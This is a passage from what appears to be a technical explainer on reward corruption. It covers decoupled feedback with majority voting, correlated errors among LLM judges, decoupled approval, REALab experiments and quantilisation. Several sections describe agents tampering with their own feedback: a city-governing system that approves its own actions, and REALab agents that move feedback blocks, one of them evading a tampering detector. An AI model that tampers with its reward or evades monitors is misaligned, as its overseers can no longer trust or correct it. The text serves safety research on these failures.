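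An observation graph shows the same structure, with a dot for each state and an arrow from s to s′ wherever the agent can observe the reward of s′ from s. With ordinary feedback, each dot has only an arrow back to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows also run between dots, and several can end at the same one. A state's vantage points are the states whose arrows end at it, and cross-checking depends on how many there are.

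### Faults that belong to a place

More readings do not help if all of them can be false. Everitt and colleagues note that their general impossibility result also applies to decoupled feedback, because without further assumptions an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

They therefore adapt the assumption of limited reward corruption. A state s now counts as free of corruption if every reading the agent gets there is either correct or blank:

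R̂ₛ(s′) = Ṙ(s′) or #, for every s′

All safe states meet this condition, and so do all but at most q of the risky states, so at most q rows of the table contain false entries. The assumption doesn't limit what those rows contain. Their entries may be too high or too low, they may be right about some rooms and wrong about others, and two bad rows may contain the same false values.

This assumes that a fault depends on where the agent is, not on what it is learning about. Water in the sensor can garble a message about the cellar as easily as one about the shower, but only while the robot is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption natural for sensory faults, but think that other errors, such as a supervisor's misjudgement, probably need a different analysis. If the owner wrongly believes that the cellar is clean and says so in every room, a whole column of the table is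 false, and every room counts as corrupt even though no sensor has failed.

### Two rooms and one possible fault

The smallest example has two states, again the kitchen and the shower, and two possible rewards, 0 and 1. The robot knows that at most one room is corrupt, so q = 1. It observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. With decoupled feedback it observes both rewards from either room, whereas with ordinary feedback it observes each room's reward only while in that room. There are four possible true reward functions, and each one implies which rooms, if any, are corrupt.

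| True reward (kitchen, shower) | Corrupt rooms under decoupled feedback | Corrupt rooms under ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | none | none |
| (0, 0) | both | shower |
| (1, 1) | both | kitchen |
| (1, 0) | both | both |

Under decoupled feedback, any true reward other than (0, 1) would make both rows of the table false. At most one room is corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the true reward is (0, 1). Under ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), which leaves three possibilities.

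In this example the remaining doubt is harmless, because the shower is at least as good as the kitchen in all three cases. It becomes harmful once rewards can take intermediate values, as it did when the observed reward was 0.6 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

The example also depends on the two rows agreeing. Suppose the robot reads (0, 0) in the kitchen and (0, 1) in the shower. One of the rooms must be corrupt, but the robot can't tell which. It knows that the kitchen is worth 0, since both rows contain that value, but the shower may be worth 0 or 1. In general, a value that appears in more than q rows of a column must be correct, because at least one of those rows is free of corruption. The agent needs more vantage points to guarantee that a column has such a value whatever the faulty rows contain.

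### Settling a reward by majority vote

Everitt and colleagues prove that the true reward function is learnable under two conditions. The class of environments must be communicating, which is the technical term for having no traps. In addition, for every state s′, at least one of the following must hold:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

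An exploration policy then exists that learns the whole of Ṙ in a finite expected number of steps.

The proof has to show that the full table determines the true rewards and that the agent can fill in the table in finite time. For the first part, one reading from a safe state is enough, because it is correct by assumption. If s′ has more than 2q vantage points, at most q of them are corrupt, so more than q give the true value, Ṙ(s′). The true value is therefore the majority reading, even if all the false readings agree.

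Suppose rooms 1 and 5 of the five-room house are corrupt, and the robot can observe every room's reward from any room. The true rewards of rooms 1 to 5 are 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Robot is in | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 (corrupt) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
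| Room 5 (corrupt) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An agent with ordinary feedback sees only the diagonal of this table (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1), and a Bayesian agent with only those readings could end up in room 5 and lose 0.8 per step. With the full table and q = 2, the agent has five vantage points on each room, one more than 2q. The true values of rooms 1 and 5 each win the vote three to two, even though the two corrupt rows are identical.

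Without room 4, the house has only four vantage points on each room. Two rows give room 1 a reward of 1 and room 5 a reward of 0.2, and the other two give the reverse. Either pair could be the corrupt one, so the vote is tied, and further exploration will not break the tie.

Repetition codes, a simple way to protect messages against transmission errors, have the same threshold. The sender repeats each bit several times and the receiver takes the majority value. If errors can flip up to q copies, the receiver needs at least 2q + 1 copies to be sure of recovering the bit.

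Everitt and colleagues mention that a similar theorem holds under slightly weaker conditions if the agent works out which states are corrupt and then ignores them. Suppose room 4 is back, but the robot cannot observe room 5's reward from there. The vote on room 5 is then tied at two against two, but the vote on room 1 is still three to two, which shows that rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt. Once the robot discards everything it read in those two rooms, the remaining readings of room 5 are all 0.2. This works because a fault affects the room where readings are taken, so one proven error is reason to distrust every reading from that room. After the agent has identified k corrupt states, at most q − k others can be corrupt, so observing a state from more than 2(q − k) of the remaining vantage points is enough to find its true reward.

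These conditions are mild compared with the assumptions in the negative result for Bayesian agents. The agent need not be able to stay put, and high rewards need not be common. Corruption can also be widespread. In a house with a thousand rooms, 499 can be corrupt if the agent can observe every room from every other room. With ordinary feedback, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so the conditions hold only if every state is safe or q is 0.

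The vote is only as reliable as the bound q. If three of the five rooms were corrupt and gave the same false value, that value would win, and the table would show no sign of the error. If the three gave different false values, there might be no value with three votes. The agent could then at least infer that the designers had set q too low.

### Rewards that stay hidden

The theorem requires every state to meet one of the two conditions, so a single state that the agent cannot observe from anywhere breaks the guarantee. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study what an agent should do about such gaps. In their model, a second process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward it has earned. The agent can influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button or moving to an area with measuring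 instruments. If a human supervisor who gives the rewards leaves the room, the agent no longer sees its rewards, but its task stays the same.

The monitor is "truthful", which means that it either shows the true reward or hides it. Everitt and colleagues require the same of an uncorrupted state. A monitored process therefore has blanks but no false readings, so the agent has no conflicting readings to settle by vote. Some rewards may never be visible, however, and then no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues instead have the agent assign the lowest possible reward to anything it can never observe and look for the best policy under that assumption. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, a second leads to gold bars, and a third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never finds out which. The agent takes the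 gold, even if the third path leads to the chest.

The agent cannot tell a reward it has not yet seen from one it will never see. If it is pessimistic from the start, it may stop looking for rewards that it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that alternates between acting on the pessimistic values and searching for rewards it has not yet observed. They prove that the number of steps it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem, whether or not all rewards are observable.

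The same caution would limit the damage from a tied vote. In the four-room house, one of rooms 1 and 5 is worth 1 and the other 0.2, but the robot can't tell which. If it counted both as 0.2, it would settle in room 3, where all the readings are 0.6, and lose 0.4 per step. If it picked the wrong one of rooms 1 and 5, it would lose 0.8 per step.

### How long the learning takes

For the second part of the proof, Everitt and colleagues measure how hard it is to get around an environment by its diameter D, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the shortest average time. D is the longest of these times over all pairs of states. For a class of environments, D is the largest diameter in the class. If the longest journey in a house, say from the attic to the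 cellar, takes five steps on average by the best route, D is 5.

The exploration policy in the proof is a random walk, which chooses every action at random. The bound on its expected learning time takes four steps:

1. From anywhere, some policy reaches a given state s in at most D steps on average. By Markov's inequality, it gets there within 2D steps with a probability of at least ½.
2. A random walk makes the same choices as that policy for 2D steps in a row with a probability of 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions. In any stretch of 2D steps, it therefore reaches s with a probability of at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)).
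3. The expected number of such stretches before it succeeds is at most 2|A|^(2D), so the expected time to reach s is at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps.
4. On each visit to s, the environment picks the state s′ that the agent wants to learn about with a probability of 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. This multiplies the expected time by |S|. The table has |S|² entries, and adding up the times for all of them multiplies it by |S|² again.

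The total is

4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³

For a house with ten rooms, two actions and a diameter of 5, the bound is 4 × 5 × 2¹⁰ × 1,000, or about 20.5 million steps, to fill in a table of 100 entries. With a diameter of 10, it rises to about 42 billion steps. The bound is meant to prove that the learning time is finite, and it would be useless for planning a real robot's training.

Part of the excess comes from the way the proof adds up the times. It treats each of the 100 entries as a separate search, although the robot collects other entries along the way. The exponential factor comes from the random walk, and a robot that keeps track of where its actions lead can avoid it. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm for collecting a required number of samples from each state. It treats all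 the states that still need samples as goals, and plans the shortest route to one of them from what it has learned so far, giving uncertain transitions the benefit of the doubt. When it arrives, it takes a sample and plans again. With high probability, it collects B samples in a number of steps of order

B × D + D^(3/2) × |S|² × |A|

apart from logarithmic factors.

In the ten-room house, the robot needs an average of about 29 visits to a room before the random draws have covered all ten columns of that room's row, so B is about 293 for the whole table. The two terms then come to roughly 1,500 and 2,200. The formula omits constants and logarithms, so these figures don't predict the number of steps. Doubling the diameter now multiplies the terms by 2 and 2.8, whereas it multiplied the earlier bound by 2,048. The method also suits corrupted rewards because it plans its routes from the transitions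 alone, so false reward readings can't affect them. Tarbouriech and colleagues also show that no method can do better than the order of B × D in the worst environments.

### From known rewards to vanishing regret

An agent that knows the true rewards may still fail to earn them, because it may be unsure where its actions lead. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, the time-averaged regret of the Bayesian true-reward agent still goes to zero. They prove this indirectly, by constructing a simpler policy that does well and showing that the agent cannot do much worse.

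Under the simpler policy, the agent explores at random until it knows Ṙ, and then runs UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm by Jaksch and colleagues. UCRL2 keeps a set of all the environments that are statistically plausible given the agent's observations. It picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. If the true environment yields less reward than expected, following this policy gives the agent evidence against the environment it picked. The algorithm computes a new policy whenever the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state doubles.

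Jaksch and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 1 − f, the regret of UCRL2 after t steps is at most

34 × D × |S| × √(|A| × t × log(t/f))

The diameter appears here because a mistaken experiment can take the agent to a bad part of the environment, and it may need D steps to get back. Everitt and colleagues set the failure probability f to 1/√t. A failure costs at most t, so it adds at most t × 1/√t = √t to the expected regret. If N is the bound on the exploration time, during which the policy loses at most 1 per step, its total regret is at most

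N + c × D × |S| × √(t × |A| × log t) + √t

where c is about 42. N does not depend on t, and the other two terms grow more slowly than t, so regret per step goes to zero. It may take a long time to do so. For the house with ten rooms, two actions and a diameter of 5, the bound falls below 1 per step only after some 200 million steps, and until then it is uninformative, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

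The last part of the proof compares this simpler policy with the true-reward agent. By definition, the true-reward agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so no policy has a lower expected regret under that prior. Suppose its regret in some environment μ′ grew in proportion to time, at a rate of k per step. The prior gives μ′ a positive probability b(μ′), so the agent's expected regret would grow at a rate of at least b(μ′) × k. The simpler policy's expected regret grows more slowly than any fixed rate, so it would eventually be lower than the agent's, which contradicts the agent's optimality. If b(μ′) were very small, such as one in a million, the contradiction would only take much longer to appear.

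This theorem holds for any prior that gives every environment a positive probability, unlike the negative result for Bayesian agents, which needs a special condition on the prior. With readings from enough vantage points, the agent can determine the true rewards whatever it believed at the start.

The prior still affects how soon regret becomes small, and this leaves a gap in the proof. The proof bounds the agent's regret in an environment μ by the simpler policy's expected regret divided by μ's prior probability, b(μ). In a finite class, the bound for the environment with the lowest prior probability covers every environment. But the theorem also allows countably infinite classes, where prior probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero. For these classes, the proof shows that time-averaged regret goes to zero in each environment separately, but not that the worst case over the class does.

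The guarantee also depends on what the agent maximises. The observed-reward agent would gain nothing from decoupled feedback, since it could learn in the kitchen that the shower's true reward is 0 and still go there.

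## Which kinds of feedback can be cross-checked, and when does that fail?

The guarantee for decoupled feedback requires every state to have either a safe vantage point or more than 2q vantage points. Everitt and colleagues concluded that ordinary reward fails this condition, watching a person often fails it, and stories and careful human evaluation can meet it. These conclusions assume that errors come from faulty sensors. Cross-checking does not give the same protection when the person or program providing the feedback is wrong, or when the agent can influence the feedback it gets.

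### Four kinds of feedback

Ordinary reward tells the agent about the state it is in and nothing else. The three alternatives reach further:

- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person who knows the true rewards and infers them from what the person does. If the owner goes to the kitchen when she could have gone to the cellar, whatever follows from that choice must be worth at least as much to her.
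- An agent can learn values from stories, such as novels, news reports and films, which describe what people do and how it turns out.
- In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of some situation.

As an illustration, suppose a house has ten rooms, of which at most two are corrupt. Any room that the robot cannot observe from a safe place then needs at least five vantage points.

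| Feedback | Vantage points on a room | Enough for q = 2? | Verdict of Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1, the room itself | No | Works only if there is no corruption at all |
| Watching a person | 4, if the room has three neighbours and the person's choices reveal nothing further away | No | Unlikely to be a complete solution |
| Stories | 10, if the robot's radio works in every room | Yes | Can meet the condition for every state |
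| Careful evaluation | 1, a safe laboratory | Yes | Can meet the condition for every state |

Only the conclusion about ordinary reward is proved. The conclusion about watching a person is a judgement about typical environments, where a person's action mostly reveals something about states a few steps away. In a building where every room opens onto the same hall, the agent might learn about each room from enough other rooms to cross-check the information. The favourable conclusions about stories and careful evaluation are also judgements. The first assumes that the agent receives stories in many places, and the second assumes that engineers can make a laboratory safe.

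The theorem also assumes that the feedback contains exact reward values the agent can compare. A story about a dirty cellar contains no number, so a program has to assign one. The program might assign 0.3 and 0.4 to two accurate stories about the same cellar, and then there may be no majority value. A person's choices don't provide exact values either, because they show only that the chosen option is at least as good as the others. The theorem therefore shows how stories could help an agent that can already interpret them reliably, but not how the agent would learn to interpret them.

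The safer kinds of feedback are also harder to provide. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that learns from ordinary reward is often much easier to build than one that learns by watching people, which in turn may be more feasible than one that learns from stories or careful evaluations. They expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest, because each source can add vantage points that the others lack. People also combine sources when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

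### Misreading a person

Everitt and colleagues report, from informal discussions at conferences, that researchers disagreed about whether reward corruption could mislead an agent that learns by watching people. Some argued that such an agent was immune because it treats what it sees only as evidence about the true reward, and so has nothing to gain from false evidence. Others replied that a person's behaviour is another signal that depends on the true reward, and that an agent relying on it is as exposed as any other.

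Everitt and colleagues answered with an example that has two states, which we can call the kitchen and the shower. The robot can go to either room, or it can wait and let its owner influence where it goes. In the kitchen, her actions have no effect. In the shower, she can push the robot towards the kitchen or hold it back, but neither action always works. Whenever the robot waits in the shower, it sees her hold it back, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen anyway, which has two possible explanations.

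| | The shower is corrupt | The shower is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Room the owner prefers | Kitchen | Shower |
| What she does in the shower | Pushes the robot towards the kitchen | Holds the robot back |
| What the robot sees her do | Hold it back | Hold it back |
| Chance that the robot ends up in the kitchen | 50%, because her push often fails | 50%, because her hold often fails |

Both explanations predict the same observations and movements, so the robot can't learn which is right, however often it waits in the shower. If it thinks the sensor is more likely to be working than faulty, it concludes that she prefers it in the shower and stays there permanently. If she wanted it in the kitchen, its regret is as high as possible. A robot with the opposite prior would stay in the kitchen, and would be just as wrong if the sensor worked.

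This example disproves the claim of immunity. The robot never tries to corrupt its evidence, and it wants what its owner wants, but it can't find out what that is because all the information about both rooms comes from the shower. Each room therefore has a single vantage point, which may be corrupt. If the owner's actions also mattered in the kitchen, and the designers knew that the kitchen was safe, the robot could learn her preference by watching her there.

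One falsely high reading is enough to mislead an agent that learns from ordinary reward. In this example, the false observation must also fit the robot's movements, and the kitchen must contain no evidence of the owner's preferences. Everitt and colleagues note that this construction is much more elaborate, and suggest that agents that learn from people may therefore be less vulnerable.

### An evaluator who is wrong everywhere

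A sensor fault stays in one place, but an evaluator's mistaken opinion follows the agent from room to room.

Suppose the robot can ask its owner about any room while standing in any of the ten, and that the sensor garbles her answers in two of them. The cellar's true reward is 0.2, but she has not been down there for a year and thinks it is 0.9. The best room is the library, which she correctly rates at 0.8. The robot hears 0.9 for the cellar in the eight rooms with a working sensor, so it accepts that value whatever it hears in the other two. It moves to the cellar and gets 0.6 less per step than it would in the library, for as long as her opinion stays the same. If a fault happened to turn her 0.9 into the correct 0.2, the robot would conclude that the room where it heard this was corrupt, and might discard everything else it had heard there.

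This is consistent with the theorem, under which all ten rooms would count as corrupt, not two. But the designers might not discover that they had set q too low, because they would also expect the rooms to agree if the answer were right. A safe laboratory doesn't help either, because it keeps water out of the sensor but doesn't change the owner's opinion of the cellar.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can be systematically irrational, and that the choice of stories or the evaluation of situations can be biased. The agent can still choose randomly among well-rewarded states, with or without partial cross-checking, because this method does not depend on why a reward reading is wrong.

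One remedy is to ask several evaluators. A majority is right about the cellar whenever fewer than half of them misjudge it, so its reliability depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Suppose each evaluator is wrong about 10% of rooms. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 2.8% of rooms, and a majority of nine about 0.09%. Now suppose that all evaluators misjudge the same 5% of rooms, and that the rest of their errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong about 5.8% of rooms, and adding more evaluators cannot bring this below 5%.

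### How often evaluators share their mistakes

Language models often serve as evaluators of other models, and recent studies have measured how far their errors coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli summarised the overlap in errors with the effective number of judges,

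k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited supply of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. On 51 items, all nine models were wrong, although they did not always choose the same wrong answer. No limit on the number of mistaken judges would make a vote safe for those items. The majority was right on 72.0% of all items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining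 the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when given the correct answers.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained between 7% and 14% of the gap on this dataset, so hard questions do not fully account for the overlap.

More capable judges may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. However, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right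 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point above their individual average.

Adding weaker judges made a panel more diverse and slightly more accurate. The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the share of pairs on which the majority was right rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of this gain in accuracy may come from ties, which counted as errors and were possible with six judges but not with eleven. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own.

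It is less clear whether judges from different developers are more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and also between models with the same developer or base architecture. But among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data cannot separate them.

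Shared errors also limit methods that treat disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when human ratings differ or when the agent's own estimates of an action's value differ. In experiments with simulated annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the expected error in a reward never exceeds a bound that rises with both kinds of disagreement. If every annotator makes the same mistake and the agent's estimates agree, both kinds of disagreement are zero and the bound is at its lowest. Either the assumption is then false, or the bound is at least as large as the shared error everywhere and gives little useful warning.

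Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. These examples serve as a safe vantage point, but their usefulness depends on the labels being correct, which is a stronger requirement than a working sensor.

### When the agent influences its own feedback

In the examples so far, the agent found existing faults, but an agent may also cause them. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine an AI system that governs a city according to preferences that residents submit through a website. While trying out improvements to the site, the system learns that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It approves all of its own actions, including the act of approving them, and the residents'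 views gradually stop mattering.

The system's reward predictor learns from human feedback how much reward to give each situation. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two incentives for the agent to corrupt that feedback. The incentive is direct if the agent prefers certain actions because the false feedback will teach the predictor to give high rewards, and indirect if it prefers them for some other reason and corrupts the feedback as a side effect. An indirect incentive is dangerous mainly when the corrupted feedback reinforces the behaviour that produced it. Otherwise, the agent eventually changes its behaviour, and people can correct the predictor.

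Cross-checking can help with both. If the predictor has already learned from feedback in trusted situations that tampering is bad, the agent expects a low reward for it. A direct incentive may still survive this penalty. Suppose that flooding the website lowers the system's reward by 0.5 per step for the first 1,000 steps, until the flood has changed the predictor's estimates, and then raises it by 0.3 per step. The system recovers its loss after about 1,670 more steps, so a patient agent would accept the penalty. Making the predictor learn more slowly would postpone the gain, but it would also slow honest corrections. Everitt and Hutter conclude that decoupled feedback is valuable against corruption but may not be enough on its own.

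### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the advantage that tampering gives an action. The agent learns from approval, a person's rating of how good an action would be, counting its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent favours the action with the highest approval at each step and does not plan ahead.

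In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the person about the other, called the query. It uses the answer to adjust only its probability of choosing the queried action. An ordinary approval agent asks about the action it is carrying out, so an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own rating.

Suppose a robot in the hall can go to the kitchen, which has an approval of 1, or to the shower, which has an approval of 0. If it goes to the shower, the water adds 10 to whatever reading arrives at that step. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after going to the kitchen and 10 after going to the shower, so it learns to prefer the shower. A decoupled agent that goes to the shower with probability x gets these average readings:

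- 1 + 10x when it asks about the kitchen
- 10x when it asks about the shower

The kitchen leads by 1, its true advantage, however often the robot goes to the shower.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises its expected score. Let π(k) be the probability of choosing query k, and let ∇log π(k) be the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more likely. The average update is

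E[(approval of k + corruption) × ∇log π(k)]

The corruption depends on the action the agent carries out, and the agent draws the query k independently of that action. Corruption's average contribution to the update is therefore the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k). The average of ∇log π(k) is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so corruption doesn't change the average update. Large corruption can still make single updates very inaccurate.

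The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the answer whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues call this "additive query-independent" corruption and consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. A short circuit that fixes every reading at 1 violates the assumption because it overwrites the approval instead of adding to it. In the hall example, the decoupled robot would still learn in the right direction. Its average reading would be 1 for the kitchen and x for the shower, so the kitchen's lead would shrink to 1 − x and disappear only if the robot always went to the shower.

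Corruption that favours a particular query is more harmful. Suppose that going to the shower adds 10 to answers about the shower and leaves answers about the kitchen unchanged. If the robot goes to the shower a fraction x of the time, the average readings are 1 for the kitchen and 10x for the shower, so the shower looks better once x exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They suspect that guarantees may still be possible if the agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions, but leave this for future work.

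Drawing the two actions separately is not always enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Suppose the hall robot alternates between two equally long phases. It chooses the shower for 90% of its actions and 90% of its queries in one phase, and for 10% of each in the other. The original corruption, an extra 10 for every query, applies in both phases.

| | Average reading for the kitchen | Average reading for the shower |
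|---|---|---|
| Phase with 90% shower | 10 | 9 |
| Phase with 10% shower | 2 | 1 |
| All kitchen queries, or all shower queries, pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The kitchen leads in each phase, but the shower leads in the pooled figures because the robot asks most of its questions about the shower in the phase when corruption is most common. Uesato and colleagues found this kind of confounding in a small two-action problem. Their correction gives more weight to answers to queries that the agent was unlikely to make. In the hall example, this gives both phases equal weight, and the averages become 6 for the kitchen and 5 for the shower. In 100 runs of the two-action problem from random starting values, the corrected algorithm favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval.

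### Tests in a simulated room

The larger experiments, also from 2020, used *REALab*, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Most simulations send rewards to the agent through a channel it can't alter. REALab instead stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks in the simulated room, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones.

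In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking the apple ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
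| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so we should expect accidents at roughly this rate. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval disturbed the blocks at the same rate.

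Much of the improvement came from approval itself. Ordinary approval agents did not seek out the blocks, because they did not plan ahead, but they picked up blocks they came near while searching for apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Approval without decoupling might therefore be enough where opportunities to tamper are far from the best route, but much less so where the agent constantly interacts with its supervisor.

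The results are encouraging partly because REALab does not satisfy the assumption behind the proof, but they depended on favorable conditions. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, not from a person, so the evaluator was accurate by design. Training took about 100 million steps, and each result averages only two training runs, or three for ordinary reward. A human evaluator would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing what they lead to. If the evaluator mistakenly approved of the shower, decoupled approval would train the agent to go there.

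### Uncertain locations and unvisited states

The proofs for both cross-checking and decoupled approval assume that the agent knows which state it is in. For example, a robot in a five-room house can observe every room from every other, but the shower and the cellar are corrupt. With q = 2, it needs all five vantage points. If steam on the camera makes the shower look like the kitchen, the robot attributes what it hears in the shower to the kitchen and is left with four apparent vantage points. One is the corrupt cellar and another mixes true and false readings, so a vote can end in a tie. The robot might notice that readings from the "kitchen" conflict, but it would not know why.

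Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that controls everything it sees but not the feedback it gets from people. It could surround itself with images of a clean house. People could report that the house was still dirty, and the reward predictor would learn to give those images a lower reward. To get more reward, the agent would have to clean the house or find a new deception. This protection depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how many deceptions are available. It also requires a feedback channel that the agent cannot corrupt.

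A large state space is a more general obstacle, because the majority vote relies on an exploration policy that visits every state. If each state is a 20-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ states. The agent has to estimate nearly all of their rewards from the few it has checked, and those estimates can be wrong even if every check was right.

One agent that Uesato and colleagues tested shows how this can happen. They trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, and used it to penalise an ordinary-reward agent. The network detected every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper without a detector. But the agent that trained against it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which was outside the range of behaviour the network had been trained to recognise. It escaped detection while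 tampering in 46% of episodes. The guarantee for decoupled Q-learning is also limited, because it applies to a table with a separate value for each state and action. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an incentive to tamper can return when an agent has to generalise, even if the checks during training were sound.

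## Why does choosing at random among good options limit the damage?

Cross-checking needs readings of a state from other states, which many agents can't get. Everitt and colleagues therefore asked whether an agent could become more robust using only its ordinary reward signal. Both Bayesian agents in the five-room house failed because each settled on one room, and that room was a bad choice in at least one possible environment. An agent that picks at random from many well-rewarded rooms is much less vulnerable to this failure.

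Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced this idea in 2016 under the name quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market. A system that searches for the most profitable plan does not take into account whether that plan causes a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Taylor's remedy changes how the system chooses a plan but leaves its incomplete goal as it is.

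### Sampling from the top of a list

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives every option a probability. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantiliser also needs a score for every option and a top fraction p. It then chooses as follows:

1. Rank the options by score, highest first.
2. Go down the list until the options so far have a total probability of p under the base distribution. If the last option would take the total past p, count only the part of it that fits.
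3. Pick one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The quantiliser imitates the base distribution when p = 100%. As p shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring option the base distribution can produce.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of what happens in between. A language model can give three answers to a question, and the score measures their quality with a slight error.

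| Answer | Base probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and since C is rare, the score looks reliable on a typical sample of answers. But C has the highest score and the lowest true value, so a system that maximises the score always gives answer C. A quantiliser's results depend on p.

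| Top fraction p | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Discarding the lower half of the list removes B and only doubles the chance of choosing C, so the average true value rises. Keeping only the top 5% makes C twenty times as likely as it was originally, and the system would do better to ignore the score.

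### No option gains more than a factor of 1/p

Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. For every option,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/p

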